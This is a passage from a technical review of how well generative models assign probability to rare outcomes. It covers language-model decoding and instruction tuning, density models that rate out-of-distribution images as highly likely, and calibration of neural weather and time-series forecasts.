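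Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-*p* sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* and compared it with other methods by generating 5,000 passages with each from GPT-2 Large. Without truncation, the generated text was less probable under the model than human text. They attributed this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together received too much probability. Top-*k* sampling and beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, both produced text that was too probable. Top-*p* sampling came closest to the probability of human text once they had tuned *p*. As with entropy calibration, though, matching the average doesn't show that the method removed the right tokens.

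In fact, every rule removes some genuine words. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.95 removes every other surname. A fixed threshold of 0.0003 would keep several of them, but it works badly after "The", where top-*p* sampling allows more than ten thousand words. Hewitt and colleagues therefore let the threshold depend on the entropy $h$ of the next-word distribution:

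$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0009$, the threshold stays at 0.0009 until the entropy reaches about 3.5 nats. At 6 nats it has fallen to 0.00007.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a high enough threshold removes all off-support mass if the model's underestimates are limited. Suppose the model gives every token at least a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. These minimum amounts add up to $e^{-\delta}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for any token whose true probability is zero. A threshold of $1 - e^{-\delta}$ therefore removes all such tokens.

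This proof requires far higher thresholds than people use. If a model gives some genuine tokens only half their true probability, the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.5. For a threshold of 0.0003 to suffice, the model would have to give every token at least 99.97% of its true probability. Truncation must therefore work in practice because typical errors are much smaller than the worst case.

Finlayson and colleagues also tried to identify genuine tokens, meaning those with nonzero true probability, without relying on a threshold alone. A language model's output layer can produce only some of the possible distributions over its vocabulary, so training yields the closest one it can produce to the true distribution. Their method checks whether a true distribution that gave a token zero probability could have led to the same output. If none could, the token must be genuine, however low a probability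 the model gives it. In pilot tests, the method improved text when few tokens were allowed at each step.

Removing rare words matters more over a long passage. If the words that a truncation rule removes make up 2% of human text, a 200-word human passage contains four of them on average. Fewer than 2% of such passages contain none, and the truncated model could never generate the rest. Its log loss is infinite on any human passage that contains even one removed word.

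Lowering the temperature is a gentler remedy because it shrinks small probabilities without setting them to zero. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, which lowered entropy and raised log loss. The temperature that brought the calibration error to zero was about the same for models of different sizes, as expected if size does little to reduce the error.

### Instruction tuning

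People rarely see chatbot text drift into nonsense, partly because instruction tuning lowers entropy. In tests by Cao and colleagues, tuning generally reduced entropy and raised the log loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, both changes were larger in larger models, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. This pattern with size did not hold in every model family. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, which Cao and colleagues suspect came from a problem in how they tokenized the text. Part of the increase in log loss is to be expected, since developers tune chat models to answer requests rather than to continue encyclopedia articles.

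In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a similar fall in entropy on tasks closer to ordinary use, such as answering exam questions and writing stories. They report the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Tuning reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. Training on example answers reduced the branching factor more than training on preferences did in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (42% against 21%), but less in the 13-billion-parameter version (15% against 26%).

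In these tests the branching factor usually fell as the text got longer, even in base models, while Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used top-*p* sampling with *p* = 0.9, which removes most of the tokens that start a drift. This leaves the opposite tendency, for a model to become more predictable as its context fills with its own text. Holtzman and colleagues saw an extreme form of this in GPT-2, where each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more likely.

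Yang and colleagues also replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. This suggests that unfamiliar text raises entropy, but that with truncation the effect fades, whereas in the simplified theory it is permanent.

Truncation doesn't explain the low entropy of tuned models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared base and tuned models on choosing a whole number from a range, and tuning lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair. Adding truncation typically changed the distribution by a total variation distance of only 0.035. One base model, Gemma-2-2B, was close to uniform over 30 numbers. Its most likely number had a probability of 5%, compared with 3.3% under a uniform distribution.

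Lower entropy is an improvement if accuracy has risen to the same degree, but often it hasn't. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), tuning lowered the entropy of models' answers on every multiple-choice benchmark, but accuracy didn't consistently rise. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model gave an average of 9.3 different answers per question, and the tuned model gave 3.6. The study counted answers as different if they shared too few word pairs, so some of the base model's variety was probably in wording rather than meaning.

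### Calibration without the cost

Truncation, lower temperatures and instruction tuning all reduce entropy by making some human text less probable. In principle, this cost is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues showed that a different kind of temperature adjustment removes the calibration error without raising the log loss. Ordinary temperature adjusts each next-token distribution separately. Theirs adjusts the probability of a whole passage $y$:

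$$q_\alpha(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1+\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1+\alpha}}.$$

The log loss on human text is lowest at the value of $\alpha$ where its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. For this family of distributions, that happens exactly when the entropy equals the log loss. Because $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, the best value can't have a higher log loss than the original. However, the denominator is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible passage, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{1000}$ passages of 1,000 tokens.

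Cao and colleagues replaced this sum with something a computer could calculate in a reasonable number of steps, at least in theory. Their method adjusts each candidate token according to its future entropy, the expected entropy of the rest of the passage if the model chooses that token. The adjusted probability is proportional to

$$q(y_t)^{1+\alpha_t}\, e^{-\alpha_t F(y_t)},$$

where $F(y_t)$ is a prediction of the future entropy and $\alpha_t$ is fitted to human text. If two tokens are equally likely but one leads to 4 nats more entropy, then $\alpha_t = 0.1$ changes their odds from even to about 3 to 2 in favour of the more stable one. A rare word that leads to sensible text loses less probability than an equally rare word that leads to nonsense, a distinction that truncation can't make.

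Cao and colleagues proved that if the predictions are accurate, this method brings the entropy close to the log loss without raising the log loss. But it needs a separate predictor for each candidate token at each position, or 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens. Training each one requires generating many continuations of many passages. The proof also assumes that the predictors work well on new text, which nobody has tested at this scale.

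Looking only a few tokens ahead takes much less computation. Braverman and colleagues used the entropy of only the next word, which lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's generated text by almost 20 points. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, Ahmed and Singh (2026) look four tokens ahead and save computation by skipping tokens that have no chance of being chosen. The entropy of their generated text stayed close to the target, while top-*k*, top-*p* and min-*p* sampling missed it even after tuning.

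A language model acting as judge preferred stories from Ahmed and Singh's method to those from min-*p* sampling 58% of the time. On a sample of school maths problems, the method was right 85% of the time, compared with 79% for always choosing the most probable token. All the accuracies they report for this test are multiples of 1/82, so the sample probably had 82 problems, which would make the difference only five problems.

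## Density models shown data unlike their training data

Density models trained on images often give a higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data. Researchers call inputs from a different source than the training data out-of-distribution, and they call the density that a model gives an input its likelihood. Using low likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs assumes the opposite pattern. For example, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles would have to give similar photographs a high likelihood and everything else a low one.

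### Higher likelihood for the wrong dataset

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) documented the problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They also trained a Glow model on FashionMNIST, greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, the log loss in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

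| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value means the model assigns a typical image of a house number about $10^{994}$ times the density of a typical test photograph.

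The same reversal occurred with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image value by value, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from vectors of random numbers. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The reversal did not occur when the datasets were swapped, as a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers. Very simple images received the highest densities. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform grey image had 0.589 bits per dimension and random noise had 15.773, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

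### How a flow computes a density

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image $x$ into a vector of the same length, which should look like a draw from a simple density $p_Z$, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term, the volume term, is the logarithm of the factor by which $f$ stretches a small region around $x$. For example, suppose the data are normal with standard deviation 0.5 and $f(x) = 2x$. The function doubles every length, so the density at $x$ is twice the standard normal density at $2x$. Without that factor of 2, the density would integrate to one half instead of 1.

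Glow and RealNVP, a similar flow, build $f$ from coupling layers. Each layer leaves half the values unchanged and feeds them to a network, which outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for each of the other values. The layer adds $t$ to each of those other values and multiplies the result by $e^s$, which adds $s$ to the volume term.

When Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms, house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on $p_Z$, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. House numbers still had higher density than photographs in a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image. A rough approximation of that version's density suggested a simpler cause. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them, and the density is highest near the middle. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey did raise the density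 of images from both datasets.

### High density with almost no probability

A density becomes a probability only when multiplied by a volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter far more than the density. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, the density at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume of a thin shell at that distance is proportional to $r^{d-1}$. The probability of landing in the shell is proportional to their product,

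$$r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$.

In a standard Gaussian with $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, the same number as a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 from the centre, close to $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. The density at the centre is about $10^{667}$ times the density at $\sqrt{d}$, but fewer than one sample in ten trillion lands within 50 of the centre. A model that matched this distribution exactly would be perfectly calibrated, yet a test that flags low-density inputs would never flag the centre.

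PixelCNN gives each image a probability instead of a density, but it can still give an atypical image a higher probability than a typical one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but in practice it never occurs, because vastly more sequences have around 600 heads.

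The typical set of a distribution is the set of outcomes whose log loss is close to the distribution's entropy. For a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, it is the thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging a batch of images if its average log loss is too far from the training average in either direction (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019). On a model trained on CIFAR-10, their test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

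The test fails when a model gives unfamiliar data about the same densities as its training data. A Glow model trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same densities as faces. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothes, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letter images.

### What training leaves to the network

Minimising log loss on a finite training set fixes the density only at the training images, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They take any bounded density and keep it unchanged in balls around the training images, small enough to contain at most half of the probability. They then move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around any other images. Shrinking those balls makes the density there as high as desired without changing the training loss.

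Testing on new photographs would reveal this model's failure, because it gives almost all of them zero density. But held-out data don't constrain the density elsewhere much more tightly than training data do. As with Model C, moving 1% of the probability elsewhere raises the average log loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with the CIFAR-10 model's average of about 7,400 nats per image. If that 1% went into a small enough region, the density there could be arbitrarily high.

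Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the network's built-in tendencies determine which unfamiliar images get a high density. A coupling layer can use a large scale $s$ and keep its output near zero only if the shift $t$ nearly cancels the original value. The density is therefore high when the network can predict half of the pixel values from the other half. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can learn to predict pixels from those nearby, which works on almost any smooth image. A flow trained on images of clothes predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

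When Kirichenko and colleagues restricted the networks inside the coupling layers to pass on less local detail, a flow trained on images of clothes gave them a higher density than images of digits, reversing the earlier ranking. The same change narrowed the density gap between images of faces and house numbers but didn't reverse their ranking.

Flows trained on features from an image classifier distinguished the training dataset from other datasets better than flows trained on pixels. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random image from the training dataset's test split gets a higher density than a random image from another dataset. For flows trained on faces and tested against house numbers, AUROC was 6% with pixels and over 99.9% with features. For flows trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, it was 6% with pixels and 73% with features. The features had 1,792 dimensions,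 so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

The reversal can appear even before training. In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) show that a RealNVP initialised with zeros gave other datasets a higher density than faces. They call the problem "overconfidence", but it concerns the ranking of densities and doesn't mean the predicted distribution is too narrow.

### Entropy and dimension

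The reversal also occurs without a neural network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 2% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers. Part of the explanation must therefore lie in the data.

In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point to entropy as a reason density models can assign high densities to data unlike their training data. A model's average log loss on a dataset is the data's entropy plus the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model, so low-entropy data can get a high average log density even when the divergence is large. Suppose the model and its training data both follow the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and the new data follow a normal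 distribution with the same mean and half the standard deviation. The new data's entropy is 2,129 nats lower than the training data's, and their KL divergence from the model is 977 nats. Their average log density is therefore 1,152 nats higher than the training data's, even though the model matches the training distribution perfectly.

Dividing a model's density by that of a reference model cancels the entropy term on average. How well this works depends on the reference. Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 86% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, using a PixelCNN-type model with an image compressor as the reference. In another test, a flow with a reference model trained on distorted images got only 30%.

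The entropy argument assumes that the training distribution can produce the new images. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no possible images in common, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign zero density to SVHN's house numbers. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may also contribute. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) goes further, attributing the failures to model error and disputing the claim that relevant out-of-distribution datasets lie where the true density is high.

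Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also think that the datasets don't overlap, but they argue that a model can make this error while giving the unfamiliar images almost no total probability. Their explanation uses intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary and still belong to its dataset. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts nearly all its probability on a thin sheet, and a share $\delta$ on a thin thread far away. If the sheet is $\sigma$ long and wide, the thread is $\sigma$ long, and both are $\varepsilon$ thick, the thread's density is about $\delta\sigma/\varepsilon$ times the sheet's. With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the thread is 100 times as dense, though only one sample in 10,000 lands on it.

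Each additional direction the thread lacks multiplies the ratio by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If house numbers varied in 500 fewer directions than photographs and $\sigma/\varepsilon$ were 100, a model could assign only a millionth of its probability to house numbers and the ratio would still be $10^{994}$.

Kamkari and colleagues tested this by flagging images with either a low density or a low estimated intrinsic dimension. They used flows and diffusion models, and treated the diffusion models as continuous flows to compute their densities. The table gives AUROC values.

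| Training data and foreign data | Flow, density alone | Flow, density and dimension | Diffusion, density alone | Diffusion, density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 6% | 94% | 6% | 94% |
| Clothes, digits | 7% | 95% | 24% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 39% | 66% | 36% | 65% |

The improvement supports the idea that the misleading images are simpler, but it doesn't measure how much probability the models assign to them. A flow trained on images of clothes also assigned higher density to images of digits than to its own samples. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against poor fit as the cause, but it isn't decisive, because a model can generate convincing images of clothes and still assign the wrong density to digits.

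Recent work supports a link between simplicity and high density even among images similar to the training data. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports that greyscale images in the ImageNet test set got much higher densities than colour ones, enough to form a separate peak in the distribution of densities. A greyscale image has three equal colour values at every pixel, so it can vary in only a third as many directions as a colour one.

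In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) manipulated entropy by adding more noise to images less similar to a stored set of training images. This restored the expected ranking, even when the flow received only the noise. The result confirms that entropy strongly affects likelihood, but the information about which inputs were unfamiliar came from comparison with the stored images, not from the flow.

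*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared RealNVP models of various sizes trained on faces and found little connection between a model's quality and how well it detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. New methods therefore don't rely only on the likelihood of a single image. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests goodness of fit in a latent space, while *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares batches using likelihoods from every node of a model.

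### Measuring the probability itself

Likelihood is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images, but that doesn't show that the model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns too much total probability to house numbers. To test that, researchers need to measure what share of the model's samples are house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the model never generated images resembling house numbers, though a count of zero can't rule out a very small share.

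The published likelihoods put a much tighter limit on that share. If a model trained on house numbers gives every image in a set at least $K$ times the density that the CIFAR-10 model does, the set's probability under the CIFAR-10 model is at most $1/K$, because its probability under the house-number model is at most 1. Glow scored 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers when trained on SVHN, and 2.389 when trained on CIFAR-10. For a house number with the average gap, $K$ is about $10^{307}$. If most house numbers are anywhere near that average, the CIFAR-10 model gives them practically no total probability, despite their high density. The averages don't rule out a much smaller $K$ for some house numbers.

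A model can give foreign images a lower density and still estimate density poorly. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so they could compute a lower bound on each image's true log density. They made outliers by setting to zero half of the numbers from which the VAE generates an image, which gave images with a higher density than ordinary samples. They then trained a PixelCNN-type model and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, on 80,000 of the VAE's samples. The energy-based model separated the outliers from ordinary samples much less than the true distribution did, even though earlier work had found that such models could give house numbers a lower density than photographs.

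A direct way to test whether a model gives too much probability to a group of images would be to choose the group in advance, such as pictures with no recognisable object, and compare how often it appears among the model's samples and among held-out photographs. Raters or a classifier would have to sort both sets in the same way, and if the group is rare, the classifier's false positives could outnumber the real cases. This test could detect probability on images that belong to neither dataset in a two-dataset comparison, which the comparison itself would miss. Such images are the visual equivalent of the ill-formed strings in the artificial-language experiment.

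## Forecasts checked against what happened

Weather is the best-documented test of whether neural networks give rare events the right probability, because forecasters routinely choose a group of rare events in advance and count them, which is hard to do with images. They can fix a temperature threshold years ahead and learn within days which of hundreds of thousands of places exceeded it.

### Record heat

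Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested ensemble forecasts from two neural weather models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. They compared these forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and with a statistically corrected version of it. The correction adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread using its past errors at each location, and outputs a normal distribution.

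A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded the highest value for the same place, month and time of day between 1979 and 2017. The table gives the occurrence ratio (observed records divided by forecast records) for forecasts made 72 hours ahead. It also gives the share of records hotter than every ensemble member, which varied with lead time (12 to 120 hours).

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio for records | Records hotter than every member |
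|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | about 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 (range over all heat thresholds) | 11–21% |
| Physics-based ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.72 | 9–16% |

About 148 records occurred for every 100 that the physics-based ensemble predicted. Its distributions were too narrow, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for short-range forecasts. It under-forecast records more than less rare events, such as temperatures in the hottest 10%, of which about 114 occurred for every 100 predicted.

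The corrected ensemble had the opposite fault and over-forecast records. Judging by its PIT histogram and spread-skill ratio, it was well calibrated overall, but it was not calibrated in the tail. Wessel and colleagues suggest that a normal distribution has too heavy a tail for record temperatures.

The two neural models over-forecast records by only about 3% to 6% and predicted the severity of extremes well. WeatherNext 2's results are notable because its developers trained it on the CRPS, and the wind-speed models trained on the CRPS in the 2025 work on tail calibration were all miscalibrated in the tail. On the Brier score for records, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%.

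The share of records above every member counts only cases in which a record happened, so it does not penalize forecasting too many records. The corrected ensemble did at least as well as the neural models on this measure partly because it over-forecast records. The high share for the physics-based ensemble, however, is consistent with its other results. For noon on 19 July 2022, when London exceeded its earlier record, that ensemble became more certain of a lower temperature as the day approached. The observed temperature was above all 50 members at both 36 and 12 hours ahead.

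All of these results come from a single year. Record temperatures cluster in heatwaves, so the data contain far fewer independent events than records. As a result, the neural models' ratios, which are close to 1, may differ from it only by chance.

### The dispute over single-value forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to Wessel and colleagues, the study found that AI models underestimated both how often records happened and how extreme they were compared with physics-based models, especially for heat.

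The disagreement is largely about what the forecasts represent. Earlier studies mostly tested AI models that output one temperature per place and time, and often compared them with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Developers train these AI models to minimise squared error, and the mean of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected squared error. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, so it can produce a record even when one is unlikely.

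Suppose the temperature on each of 1,000 days is normally distributed around 30 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 33 °C. About 67 days will break the record. A perfect forecast of the mean is 30 °C every day, so it predicts no records and is at least 3 °C too low on every day that has one. A perfect simulation draws each day's temperature at random from the same distribution. It predicts about 67 records, but only four or five of them fall on the right days. Counting predicted records makes the simulation look much better than the forecast, even though its squared error over all days is twice as large.

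This argument explains why a single-value AI model would under-forecast records even if it had learned everything possible about the weather, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on records than the mean of the physics-based ensemble. A random member of an ensemble should be above the mean about half the time, but HRES was above it for more than 80% of records. A random draw also has a larger expected squared error than the mean of its distribution, even when the outcome is a record. HRES must therefore have differed from an ordinary member in some way that reduced its errors on records. In 2022 it ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, which may have let it represent some hot places better.

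Both findings can be true. Anyone who treats a single-value AI forecast as a possible temperature will get too few warnings of record heat, but using the probabilities from the two neural ensembles would have avoided this problem in 2022. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still perform poorly in conditions beyond their training data.

A model that predicts a single value can also produce an ensemble if forecasters run it from many slightly different starting conditions. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with three AI models and four ways of altering the starting conditions. In forecasts for the 2022 floods in Pakistan, these ensembles had slightly less spread than ensembles from systems designed to give probabilities. The results depended much more on the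 model than on how its starting conditions were altered. The study's main test for extremes measured how well the ensembles distinguished extreme days from other days, not whether their probabilities were right.

### Which temperatures count as true

Most places on a global grid have no thermometer, so researchers usually compare forecasts with an analysis, an estimate of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The main results above use the analysis that HRES starts from. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had both been fine-tuned on this analysis.

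ERA5, an older analysis that many studies use, contains 622,799 record temperatures for 2022, and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. About half of the records in ERA5 and 60% of those in the HRES analysis are missing from the other dataset, although many of the mismatches are between nearby places or days.

When Wessel and colleagues repeated the test with ERA5 as the truth, both neural ensembles were much too narrow overall. The physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead but a worse one 84 hours ahead. Most of the neural models' loss came from records that appeared only in the HRES analysis. The models had given these records a high probability, so the forecasts counted as hits against HRES but false alarms against ERA5.

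The neural models did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every forecast in the neural ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are expected because a forecast for an area about 25 km across can't reproduce every local extreme. Still, the excellent occurrence ratios were measured against a dataset that the neural models had been tuned to reproduce, and the models' probabilities may be less reliable for the temperature at a particular station.

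### Tropical cyclones

Storms are a harder test than temperature because they are rarer events and a forecast can get a storm's location right but its strength wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For the 53 storms in 2025, it compared FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) and the operational version of GenCast (WeatherGen) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

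Each forecast's score is the logarithm of a smooth density, fitted to the ensemble members' predicted storm positions and evaluated at the storm's actual position. FGN gave the actual position a higher density than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did so for 78%. FGN's average advantage was 0.93 nats, so it typically gave the actual position about 2.5 times the density. Earlier AI models had a smaller advantage on the storms of 2021 to 2023, with GenCast beating the physics-based ensemble for 68% of them and FourCastNet 3 for 58%.

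These scores leave out any ensemble member in which the tracking program found no matching storm. On average, the program found a match in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the physics-based ensemble's. The study included only storms that happened, so it couldn't test whether a model predicts cyclones that never form.

Both neural models underestimated peak winds in short and intermediate forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The researchers took the strongest wind in each member before averaging, so averaging can't have weakened the peaks here as it did in single-value forecasts. The selection of storms could explain part of the error. Many young storms never reach hurricane strength, so even calibrated forecasts will look too weak, on average, for the ones that do. But the physics-based ensemble had a smaller error on the same storms.

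Training data are another possible cause. Both neural models learned mainly from ERA5, in which cyclone winds are known to be too weak. Their predicted storms resembled ERA5's storms more than those in the HRES analysis used for fine-tuning. The storms were otherwise realistic. The rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

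Rank histograms of wind speed suggested that both neural ensembles had too little spread in 2025. Observed winds fell outside the ensemble's range too often, and more often above it than below, both for the strongest winds at each place over the whole forecast and for winds at intermediate lead times. The histograms were close to flat for the longest forecasts, but most of the storms had faded by then. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread in several of the same tests, although it had too little for land temperatures in 2022. ECMWF had upgraded it in between, so the difference can't be attributed to the variable alone, but a result for one variable and year can't be assumed to hold for another.

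### Time series

A time-series foundation model trains on a large collection of series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, and then forecasts new series without further training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five of these models on six datasets covering online reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, reported crimes and patents. For central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, they compared the stated coverage with the share of outcomes that fell inside, and averaged the differences.

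On five of the datasets, the average difference for each model was between −6 and +11 percentage points, where a positive number means overconfidence. Most of these differences were within 5 points of zero, and they were not consistently positive or negative. On the patent data, all five models were overconfident, by 3 to 20 points. Adler and colleagues think these models avoid the systematic overconfidence of image and language models because their training loss directly rewards correct quantiles.

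The foundation models were also much better calibrated than ARIMA, a standard statistical method, but this comparison may overstate their advantage. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been even on pure random noise, which ARIMA can in principle model perfectly. The way the study fitted ARIMA or computed its intervals may have caused this, so the foundation models' own errors are better evidence of their calibration than their lead over ARIMA is.

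In another experiment, the researchers replaced each model's output layer with one that predicts a normal distribution, and the new forecasts were consistently underconfident. An output layer that predicts a fatter-tailed Student *t* distribution did much better, probably because a normal distribution has to widen everywhere to allow for occasional large values. For example, if outcomes follow a Student *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 80% interval of a normal distribution with the same variance contains 89% of them. But the normal distribution's far tails are too thin, so a model can be underconfident by this test and still underestimate the chance of rare events.

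Long forecasts were overconfident whenever the models had to build on their own predictions. A model that predicts 64 steps at a time can reach 256 steps by treating its first 64 predictions as data. If it feeds back only its median prediction, it discards its uncertainty about those steps. Drawing 100 random paths and continuing each one separately works better, but the forecasts were still overconfident. One reason is that the models draw the steps within a block independently, although real values tend to stay high or low together. Language models sampled without truncation instead drift towards too much entropy.

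The study says little about rare events, because its most extreme quantiles were the 10th and 90th percentiles.

### How pooling hides errors

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extended the comparison to 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, and showed how much measured calibration depends on which forecasts are pooled. Pooling early and late steps of a forecast can let their errors cancel, like the summer and winter errors in the earlier temperature example.

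The researchers measured the average gap between each quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it, for the nine levels from 10% to 90%. They first pooled all forecast steps, then measured each step separately, and finally also took account of the predicted value. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | All steps pooled | Each step separately | Each step, by predicted value |
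|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Measuring each step separately raised the error by 40% on average. Some increase is inevitable because smaller groups give noisier estimates, and noise accounts for roughly half or more of the rise from the second column to the third. But significance tests confirmed real differences between steps in most combinations of model and dataset, and by predicted value also in most.

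Averages can hide large errors where a forecast matters most. When Moirai-Small predicted its highest pollution levels, 27% of the outcomes fell below its predicted 10th percentile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion on Seattle roads, 29% of the traffic speeds were above its predicted 90th percentile. In both cases the forecasts were too extreme, but opposite errors at other times offset these errors in the average.

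Sundial's 80% intervals were too narrow, containing only 40% of outcomes. In a test of four models further into the tails, roughly 15% of outcomes fell below Sundial's predicted 1st percentile and roughly 13% fell above its 99th, compared with the 1% expected in each tail from a calibrated model. For Chronos-T5-Small, the figures were about 13% and 7%.

The other two models, Chronos-2 and Moirai-Base, had average errors of 0.010 at the 1st percentile, which is as large as the 1% probability itself. Chance could explain much of this, since even a calibrated model would have an average error of about 0.007 with 100 independent forecasts for each step. The test can therefore rule out errors as large as Sundial's for these two models, but it can't show that they give 1% events the right probability.

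### Platt scaling and other corrections

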